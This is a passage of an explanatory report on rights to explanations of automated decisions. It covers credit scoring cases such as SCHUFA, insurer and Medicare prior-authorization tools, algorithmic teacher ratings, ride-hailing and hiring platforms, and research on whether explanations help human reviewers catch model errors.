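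A higher court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including the weight of the criteria that most influenced the scores. SCHUFA appealed, and on October 21, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that had gone against the company and sent the cases back. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether a score had harmed anyone, but the federal judges held that the right to learn the logic behind a score depends on the score having a significant effect. The claimants also have to rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague.

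On most other points, the federal court's reasoning favors the claimants. Six regional appeal courts had required a refused applicant to prove how the bank used her score, which she rarely knows. One of them, the OLG Nürnberg (2025), reasoned that the bureau couldn't be expected to supply this information because it knew no more about the bank's decision than she did. The federal judges saw that this approach could make the right worthless. An applicant now has to show only that the bureau sent a score to a company and that a refusal or other disadvantage followed soon after. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless the bureau casts doubt on that.

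If the presumption holds, the 2023 letters were inadequate. SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the types against each other. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as the widely differing scores for the same bank. It doesn't have to disclose the mathematical formula or every step of the calculation. The court rejected SCHUFA's general argument that such explanations would reveal a protected algorithm, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the full texts of the judgments. This is a considerable change from 2014, when the same court treated the weights and comparison groups as trade secrets under an older law, according to conference slides by Blasek (2025).

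The claimants also asked how meaningful their scores were, a request that resembles Jeffrey Ewert's complaint about Canadian prison assessments. The court refused it, holding that the GDPR right doesn't extend to a model's scientific soundness, which a regulator would have to check.

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the lawyer Beata Hubrig objects to the requirement of harm. She welcomes the presumption, which she calls the "lightning and thunder rule," but argues that people should be able to examine a scoring system before they are refused a loan or an apartment because of it. Her objection has some force. SCHUFA says it calculates a "base score" only for the person's own information and never sends it to companies. If that is true, the judgments raise doubts about whether people can demand an explanation of that score. But people can see the underlying data without waiting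 for a refusal, and a namesake's debt would already be visible there.

### The new rules on consumer credit

Since November 20, 2026, Directive 2023/2225, the EU's new consumer credit law, has placed a more direct duty on lenders. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a borrower, she can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, express her view and request a review by a person. These rights apply even when only part of the decision is automated, unlike those under Article 22. The lender must also tell a refused applicant if it relied on automated processing. If the refusal was based on a database, the lender must identify the database and the categories of data it considered.

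This should spare borrowers some of the argument over who made the decision, because the lender has to answer for the assessment. It may still depend on the bureau for an account of the score. The directive also covers only consumer credit, so it wouldn't help someone whom a landlord had turned down, or a customer refused an ordinary €10 phone plan. They still need the GDPR. (Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to explanation for some high-risk systems.)

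Germany adopted a new rule on scoring that took effect the same day. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, had objected to a draft that banned the use of address data without exception. Under such a ban, nobody would need an explanation to find out how many points an applicant lost for living in a poor neighborhood, though a regulator would still have to check that credit bureaus complied.

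### The data or the weights?

For a person with an error in her file, seeing the data is more useful than seeing the weights. The applicant in the example could learn from the weights how much a missed payment lowers a score, but she already knows that she didn't miss one. Restrictions on data can also help people who never ask for an explanation. On the day of its SCHUFA ruling, the EU court decided that credit bureaus were keeping records of discharged debts for too long, which could help people with an old insolvency even if they know nothing about the formula.

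Knowing the weights matters more when the data is correct. A person can't tell from an accurate address that it lowered her score, or from a list of her accounts why one bank received such different figures. The weights can also help her decide which errors are worth disputing, since most people who disputed something in the FTC study did not move into a better risk band.

Even with a simpler, more open model, some people can't tell why their score fell. In the spring of 2026 SCHUFA began replacing its old scores, which according to Blasek used more than 250 criteria, with a new one that uses twelve. vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose ratings had fallen. One man told a consumer center in Bavaria that his rating had dropped to "good" although, as far as he could see, his finances hadn't got worse. Another had more than €300,000 in ready money, but SCHUFA doesn't hold data on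 savings. A list of the twelve criteria would show the second man that his savings don't count. The first man has the same problem as K.S. in Idaho, and scoring his current data with both models would show whether the new formula caused the drop. The complaints come from people unhappy enough to contact a consumer center, so they don't show how common such drops are.

A credit bureau can also make the weights useful without publishing them, by stating what a person's score would have been without each item of data. A court in Bayreuth ordered a bureau to do this for one man in April 2025 and awarded him €3,000 in damages, in a first-instance judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025). For the applicant in the example, such a list would show 160 points next to the missed loan payment, so she would know which entry to dispute and that correcting it would be enough to get the loan.

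## Does a decision still need explaining when a person signs off on it?

When someone challenges an AI-assisted ruling, the organization often answers that a person made the decision. In Europe this can keep a case outside GDPR Article 22, which covers only decisions made solely by automated means. Who made the decision also affects which explanation is relevant. If a doctor really decided to end a patient's coverage, the patient needs the doctor's reasons more than an explanation of the model's output.

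Suppose a model predicts that a patient will be ready to leave a nursing facility after 17 days, and on day 17 a doctor signs a denial of further coverage. The patient could get the same letter in any of three cases: the doctor read the whole file and formed her own view, she glanced at the prediction and agreed with it, or she never saw the prediction but a colleague sent her the file that day because of it.

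### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Medicare Advantage is private insurance that provides Medicare benefits under contract with the US government. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, had a Medicare Advantage plan from UnitedHealthcare when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

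Lokken's estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. The program, which belongs to UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how long the patient will need to stay.

UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but can't deny it. A coordinator who can't tell whether care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 doctors. Only the doctors can issue a denial, and according to the company they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

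Even if all of this is true, the model could still affect who loses coverage. Coordinators use it to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. A doctor could judge every file carefully and still end some patients' coverage sooner than she would have if the coordinator had scheduled the check a week later. Someone could investigate this by comparing the dates of these checks with the model's predictions, without looking inside the model.

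The coordinators may also have had reasons to follow the predictions. Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected number of days. He writes that staff who missed the target risked discipline. Such a target could affect which patients' files reach a doctor, even if the doctor didn't know about it.

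In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth had told members in plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court can ask whether they did, but it can't decide under these claims whether Lokken was entitled to more care.

That made evidence about the staff more important than the details of the algorithm. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins divided the patients' requests roughly as follows:

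| Subject | UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How it works, its goals, and whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Procedures | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since 2017 | The same for types of facility where naviHealth doesn't use the model |
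| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Money | Projected savings on this type of care | The company's general revenue and profits |
| Oversight | Records of the internal AI Review Board's work on the model, and its members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

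Elkins did not think the source code was relevant to a claim of a broken promise about who would decide. It might well be relevant if the patients were arguing that the predictions were inaccurate.

She also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase warrants further investigation, but it can't show how much the model contributed, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

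The lawsuit also raises a problem with explanations that would exist even if no insurer used a model. When a patient's coverage in a nursing facility is about to end, she receives a standard notice. UnitedHealth acknowledges that she gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals, so she has to decide whether to challenge the decision before she learns much about the reasons for it.

No court has found that nH Predict denied anyone's care. Elkins explicitly left that question for later, and in May 2026 the court postponed the deadlines for gathering evidence and for arguing that the case should be a class action. Humana, another large insurer that used the tool, faces a similar lawsuit.

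### What the appeal figures leave out

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90 percent error rate" comes from the patients' complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of the denials patients appealed were reversed. According to the complaint, patients appealed only about 0.2 percent of denials.

Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole have a similar gap. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, Potter reports. Patients and their doctors appealed about 12 percent of these denials, and more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded. For every 10,000 denials, the numbers work out roughly like this:

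| | Medicare Advantage, 2023 | nH Predict, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Denials appealed | 1,200 | 20 |
| Reversed | 960 | 18 |
| Upheld | 240 | 2 |
| Never appealed | 8,800 | 9,980 |

These figures don't show how the denials in the last row would have fared on appeal. The reversal rate for all Medicare Advantage denials would be about 10 percent if every one of those had been upheld, and about 98 percent if every one had been overturned. For nH Predict, the rate could be anywhere from 0.18 percent to 99.98 percent, so the appeals are almost no help in estimating the rate for all its denials.

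People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate would be too high as an estimate for everyone. But very sick patients may give up on strong cases. As in *Mathews*, some reversals may also rest on new medical evidence rather than a mistake by the original reviewer.

A better method is to draw a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed, and have independent experts review them. The US health department's inspector general did this for a 2022 report, using 250 denials of advance approval that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. About 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, which is far below 80 percent. At that rate, the denials of 2023 would still include more than 400,000 requests that met the rules, although the rate may have changed since 2019.

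### Bulk denials at Cigna

The dispute at Cigna is about how long doctors spent on each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that over two months in 2022, the insurer's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims using a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts as a reason for the test or procedure. If it isn't, the claim goes to a doctor, who can reject many at once. Patients sued, and a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed in March 2025. The case was still pending in September 2026.

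Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool for routine, low-cost procedures, not artificial intelligence, and that it runs after patients have received the care. If so, the rule is easy to explain. The letter to the patient could name the test and the diagnosis on the claim, and say that Cigna doesn't cover that combination. Her doctor might see at once that someone had entered the wrong code.

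But that explanation would be incomplete if the letter also implied that a doctor had considered her circumstances. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The patient would need to know that no one had read hers, because it would mean no one had considered whether she had an unusual medical reason for the test. The evidence for this is in the timestamps, and an expert on the algorithm could add little to it.

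### Medicare's WISeR program

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required advance approval. In January 2026 it began requiring approval for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, requires a licensed clinician to review every denial.

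The digital-rights group EFF sued in March for records about Medicare's WISeR program and has published two large batches of them, in September and October. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports that CMS cites clinician review as a safeguard, while EFF questions whether the clinicians have enough time and authority to override the AI.

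The companies have a financial reason to deny requests because they receive a share of what Medicare saves. A company loses its payment for a denial that a patient overturns on appeal, but keeps it if nobody appeals. According to EFF, a poor quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5 to 10 percent. This doesn't show that any clinician made a bad decision, but licensed clinicians still work for companies with this incentive.

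EFF found that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved. High denial rates don't prove the denials were wrong, since CMS chose these procedures because it suspected waste. To find out, someone would have to review a sample of the requests, as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage.

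Some of the failures were much simpler. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters of complaint that CMS sent the companies early in 2026. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no letters to patients or providers. Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its "denial patterns." Genzeon and Zyter blamed the rushed start and told CMS they had fixed most or all of the problems. A blank letter gives a patient nothing to respond to, even if a clinician examined her request carefully.

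In Texas, about 62 percent of prior authorization requests are approved when first submitted, and the share rises to 84 percent after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. So about 58 percent of the requests that aren't approved at first (22 of every 38) are approved later. The physicians evidently aren't just confirming rejections, but we can't tell from these figures how often they disagreed with the AI, because some requests may have succeeded only after the patient's doctor sent missing paperwork.

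Outsiders have trouble getting better figures. When a reporter asked about denial rates, the Texas and Oklahoma companies referred the questions to CMS, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. EFF had to sue to get the information it has, and it still reports that little is known about the AI systems. Its lawsuit is an example of a strategy that Bloch-Wehba recommended for government models in *Access to Algorithms* (2020). Anyone can make a public records request, so the work doesn't have to fall on a patient who is ill or short of money.

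WISeR was still running in late 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching the program "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. Congress will have another chance to stop the program when the temporary law that funds it expires on December 11.

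### Houston's teachers

Employers also give a person the final say over decisions that rely on a score. From 2011, the Houston school district rated teachers partly with a statistical model called EVAAS, owned by the software company SAS. The model estimated how much a teacher's students had improved on tests compared with similar students elsewhere in Texas. Officials still decided whose contracts to end, but the district had set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers the model rated ineffective.

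The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which didn't audit the results and conceded that nobody could independently verify a score. The district had also told teachers that it would not correct individual mistakes promptly. Recalculating one teacher's score meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score too.

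Under an older precedent, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them. Smith allowed the due process claim to go to trial on that basis, but rejected the union's other constitutional claims. He did not find that any particular score was wrong. He also did not think the Constitution required SAS to disclose its trade secrets, because the district could instead stop basing dismissals on scores that teachers couldn't check. The district settled later that year and agreed not to use unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers.

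The official who signed a teacher's dismissal could not have helped the teacher much by explaining her own reasoning. If the official relied on the score, she could say that it was low, but she couldn't tell whether SAS had calculated it correctly. A human reviewer can take responsibility for a model's output only if she has some way to check it.

### Uber and Ola

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide how much human involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated. Uber had blocked the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud, and the drivers wanted to know why. Uber answered that specialist staff had reviewed the cases, so the decisions were not solely automated. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

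The appeal judges concluded that human involvement in Uber's decisions about its drivers was not much more than symbolic. Uber had failed to show what its reviewers were qualified to assess, and there was no sign that they had spoken to the drivers before the decisions. The judges ordered Uber to explain the decisions and rejected its argument that trade secrets justified withholding the information. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, they ordered disclosure about automated deductions from drivers' pay and about the fraud scores and earnings profiles that affected which rides drivers were offered.

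The two Uber rulings differ mostly on who had to prove what. The lower court largely took Uber's description of its review process at face value, while the appeal court expected evidence that the process had worked as described in these drivers' cases. The appeal court's approach is more reasonable, since the drivers could not have known what happened in Uber's offices.

In a much larger case that followed, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Complaints from 171 French drivers prompted the investigation, which covered incidents from 2018 to 2022. The suspensions were usually temporary, but persistently low ratings could lead to a permanent one. The authority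 also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, so the courts may still rule differently.

The drivers in the 2023 case wanted explanations so they could answer an accusation of fraud. The fine concerns an earlier question, whether Uber was allowed to make such decisions without a person at all. A driver who lost a week's income because of a false fraud alert would have benefited more from a phone call before the suspension than from a description of the alert afterward.

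### Applicants who don't know about the model

Drivers at least know they have lost their accounts. A job applicant may get a rejection without learning that software ranked her, who made it, or whether anyone read her application.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. The timing makes it unlikely that a recruiter read his application, but it doesn't prove that a model rejected him, because an employer might automatically exclude anyone without a certain license. Judge Rita Lin mentioned the timing when she allowed the case to proceed in 2024.

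In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then learn about the case and join it. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she mostly rejected Workday's attempt to dismiss newer claims, including one that the software screens out people with disabilities by using indirect signs such as gaps in their work history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. She has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

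Workday replies that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. The employer could say that it only looked at the candidates the software ranked highest. Both statements could be true, and an applicant ranked 900th might still have had no real chance of a person reading their application. The EU's top court resolved a similar problem in the SCHUFA case by asking whether the lender drew strongly on the score, and the same question would make sense for hiring.

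Two job seekers sued another company, Eightfold, in California in January 2026. They allege that it compiles profiles of applicants and scores their fit for a job from 0 to 5 without their knowledge. They argue that these profiles and scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that lets a refused borrower see her credit file. If the courts agree, applicants could see their reports and dispute mistakes before an employer rejects them. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses information from applicants and its customers.

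Experts quoted by Claims Journal attribute the small number of such lawsuits partly to applicants not knowing when employers use AI. A detailed right to an explanation would do little for an applicant who doesn't know AI was used. She first needs to be told, in the notice, that a model scored her application and which company supplied the model.

### Which records would settle it

An organization that answers a challenge with "a person decided" is making a factual claim, and it usually holds all the evidence. These records would let someone test it:

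| What the challenger needs to know | What would show it |
|---|---|
| What the model recommended, and whether the reviewer saw it before deciding | The stored output and a log of what the reviewer opened, and when |
| Whether the model influenced which cases reached a reviewer | Referral rules and review dates, compared with the model's outputs |
| Whether anyone examined this case | The time spent on the file and the number of decisions submitted together |
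| Whether the reviewer was free to disagree | Instructions, performance targets and pay rules |
| How often reviewers do disagree | Recommendations and final decisions for all cases, by reviewer |
| Why the reviewer decided as she did | Reasons she wrote at the time, with the facts she relied on |

The rate of disagreement is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 denials and the reviewers overturn 20 of them. Either the model is nearly always right or the reviewers are accepting almost anything it produces. To find out, the organization could give 200 of the cases to other qualified reviewers without showing them the recommendation. If they would approve 40, which is 20 percent rather than 2, the original reviewers are probably missing most of the model's mistakes, although the second group can be wrong too. This comparison would reveal over-reliance, which means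 accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Experiments on reviewers have also tried to measure it.

No patient can run that test while in the hospital, and few could afford the years of litigation it took to get Elkins's order. Regulators such as CMS are better placed to demand the figures for all cases and publish them. UnitedHealth objected that even naming everyone involved in its decisions would cover thousands of employees. That objection is reasonable in a lawsuit but weaker against a request for totals, which a computer can count.

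The patient needs much less. Her notice could state that a model estimated a 17-day stay, and that the doctor ended coverage because a therapist's note from day 15 recorded her walking without help. If the note was about someone else, or she fell on day 16, she would know what to dispute.

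## Do explanations help human reviewers catch a model's errors?

A reviewer who has the time and authority to disagree with a model can still miss its errors. Researchers have tested whether explanations help in many experiments. In a typical experiment, one group decides a set of cases alone, a second also sees a model's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation, such as a list of the facts that raised or lowered a score. The researchers know the correct answers and include cases in which the advice is wrong.

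Besides over-reliance on wrong advice, the researchers look for under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that is right. Suppose a model advises yes or no on 100 cases and is right about 80 of them (the numbers are invented):

| What reviewers see | Right advice rejected, out of 80 | Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 16 | 10 | 74 |
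| Advice with an explanation that makes the model seem more trustworthy | 8 | 13 | 79 |
| Advice with an explanation that reviewers can easily check | 8 | 4 | 88 |

When reviewers simply trust the model more, their accuracy rises from 74 to 79 percent because the model is usually right, but they let 13 of its errors through instead of 10. A study that reports only overall accuracy would make this look like a success, even though the reviewers have become worse at catching errors, which oversight rules require them to do.

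### What the combined studies found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

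Two tasks from the same set of experiments suggest why adding a person can lower accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule the model. If so, a reviewer's own knowledge of the cases may matter more than what she learns about the model.

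Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared AI advice with and without explanations, using studies with 7,706 participants. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the most carefully conducted studies the gain was only 0.05 and could have been due to chance, while in those with a high risk of bias it was 0.28. The gain did not differ significantly between counterfactual explanations, similar examples and lists of influential factors. Because Haag analyzed only accuracy, participants given explanations may have over-relied on the AI more, even though their accuracy rose slightly.

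Explanations may work better if people find out afterward whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. When participants received explanations but no feedback, human-AI teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When participants received both, the teams did about 0.3 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result.

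Many officials get little feedback of this kind. An insurer's doctor seldom hears that a denial was wrong, since few patients appeal. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns what the defendant would have done if released.

### Clinicians

Clinicians have taken part in more of these experiments than most other professionals who make decisions about people. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which tested whether explanations improved performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, clinicians accepted wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation.

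Some of the positive results are weaker than they look. In a study covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed correctly 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with AI advice, and 88.5 percent with advice and an explanation. The review counts the rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent as a positive effect, but 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came from the advice. The 0.8-point gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

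Even experts can rely far too much on a model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the very experienced. The researchers had made up the suggestions and began with ten correct ones to win the readers' trust, so the figures don't predict how often radiologists would miss a real product's errors.

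*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is more encouraging about experts. Four of the studies it covers found no tendency to defer to the AI, and all four gave specialists tasks that resembled their usual work. Several of the studies that did find this tendency used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Their results may therefore exaggerate how easily professionals defer, though the radiologists show that expertise doesn't reliably prevent deference.

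### Judges and parole decisions

Judges often disregard a tool's recommendations. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reanalyzed the Dane County bail trial and found that the judge departed from the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not change how often the judge was wrong. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a crime if released without cash bail.

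In Virginia, higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, according to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, concludes that the tools' effects are very modest at most and that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance. That evidence comes from only a few tools, mostly in the United States. It also concerns scores rather than explanations, and the Dane County trial did not test whether explaining a score would have helped the judge.

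*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in a parole task with 48 people who had no special expertise. When a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias appeared next to each recommendation, participants' decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone, and marginally less biased than with plain recommendations. However, the researchers simulated the charts with a random number generator, so the charts did not describe the bias of a real model. Warnings about bias evidently affect how people decide, but this experiment can't establish whether they would help people identify recommendations that really were biased.

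### Trust or checking?

There are two main accounts of why explanations often fail to help reviewers catch errors. The first is that an explanation makes a model seem competent, so people accept more of its advice whether or not it is right. Early experiments suggested this, including one from 2021 in which Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that people accepted explained advice more readily without becoming more accurate. The second, which Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld set out in 2024, is that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the advice. According to related work, people check only when this takes less effort than doing the task themselves.

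If the trust account is right, explanations should reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, as in the second row of the table of invented numbers. The checking account predicts less over-reliance when an explanation is quick to check, and little change when it isn't.

In recent experiments, explanations neither helped people catch a model's errors nor clearly made them more gullible. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7 percent of cases with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference small enough to be chance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a prediction first and its explanation afterward. When the prediction was wrong, they got 33.67 percent of cases right both before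 and after reading the explanation.

Explanations may help reviewers only when they make a model's answer easier to check. Such results fit this account if the explanations were hard to check, but researchers could claim that after any failure unless they measure the effort of checking before they see the results.

Better support comes from a court task in which checking an answer clearly took less work than starting from scratch. When a company sues over a debt and the defendant doesn't respond, a California court must verify about a dozen legal requirements before ruling for the company by default. The files average about 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes an assistant that recommends whether to find each requirement met. It quotes the passages it relies on and links to the original pages, so a reviewer can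 read the evidence far faster than she could find it herself.

The researchers gave 66 law students real cases, and those with the assistant were 5.6 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster. The gains were largest on requirements that took a long search through the documents, as we'd expect if explanations help by making advice easier to check. But no group saw the recommendations without the quotations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped beyond the advice itself. Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from speed, because the website marked any requirement that a student hadn't reached within ten minutes as satisfied.

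Some evidence beyond the three clinician studies also supports the trust account. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people were less likely to outperform the AI when a language model had written the AI's explanations to persuade them. With neutral explanations, they did about as well as when they saw only its prediction.

A third possibility is that an explanation helps when it contains information the person lacks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two earlier experiments and finds that explanations helped people detect deceptive text, which they were bad at, but added little when they judged whether a text was positive or negative, which they could already do. This doesn't show whether explanations helped people check the model's answers or just made them trust the model more, since people who are nearly guessing could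 also improve by deferring to it.

The accounts probably describe different kinds of explanation. A statement that a patient's age lowered her predicted stay by two days may make the model seem thorough, but it gives a doctor nothing to look up. If the explanation instead cites the therapist's note from day 15, the doctor can open the note and check whether it is about the right patient.

### What the laboratory leaves out

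Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. Experiments usually give people a short series of cases, many with wrong advice, and no other work. In practice, an official may see hundreds of correct recommendations before a wrong one, and may have stopped looking closely by then. Worledge and colleagues allowed ten minutes a case because their students were inexperienced, but court staff have only a few minutes. The Los Angeles Superior Court alone sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests a year.

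Pay can also affect whether reviewers want an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations showed that it penalized women or borrowers who weren't white. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This is a concern for programs like WISeR, in which the reviewing companies share in the savings from denials.

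Officials may also treat a mistake differently because a computer made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education experts to correct deliberately inaccurate marks on students' work. When a mark was too harsh, the experts' revised mark was 22 percent further from the correct one if the researchers had labeled the original as AI-generated. People are most likely to challenge decisions that are too harsh. The experts didn't face a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing over their marks. A reviewer who fears blame might check more carefully, or might follow the model because overruling it is harder to defend.

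The Dane County and Virginia studies fill part of this gap, since the judges were deciding real cases. But neither shows what effect explanations would have in a busy office, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that the design of a trial can affect how readily judges follow a tool.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimize flawed tools. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm because a person will check it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine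 Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is nevertheless becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

Michigan's unemployment agency illustrates Green's concern, because it later reversed many fraud findings that an investigator had handled after the computer. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants regarded rulings by a machine as less fair than rulings by a judge, but having a person review the algorithm's recommendation and make the final decision narrowed the gap considerably. This improvement in perceived fairness doesn't require the reviewer to catch any errors.

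Green's first claim may be too pessimistic. The Dane County judge did better than the tool alone, and Green cites evidence that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Berger and colleagues' analysis suggests that experiments may underestimate people by giving them no chance to learn. These are good reasons not to dismiss human reviewers, but Green's second claim still mostly holds, because a reviewer who catches a third of a tool's errors can still make the tool look safe.

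Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could then go ahead only after public review and democratic approval. It could still use human review, and could provide the required evidence by planting known errors among reviewers' cases and counting how many they catch. It would be reasonable to ask offices that use no algorithm for the same evidence. Worledge and colleagues audited 100 default judgments that a California court had granted and found four with defects so serious that the court should have refused them.

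## Can current explanation methods show that a decision was wrong?

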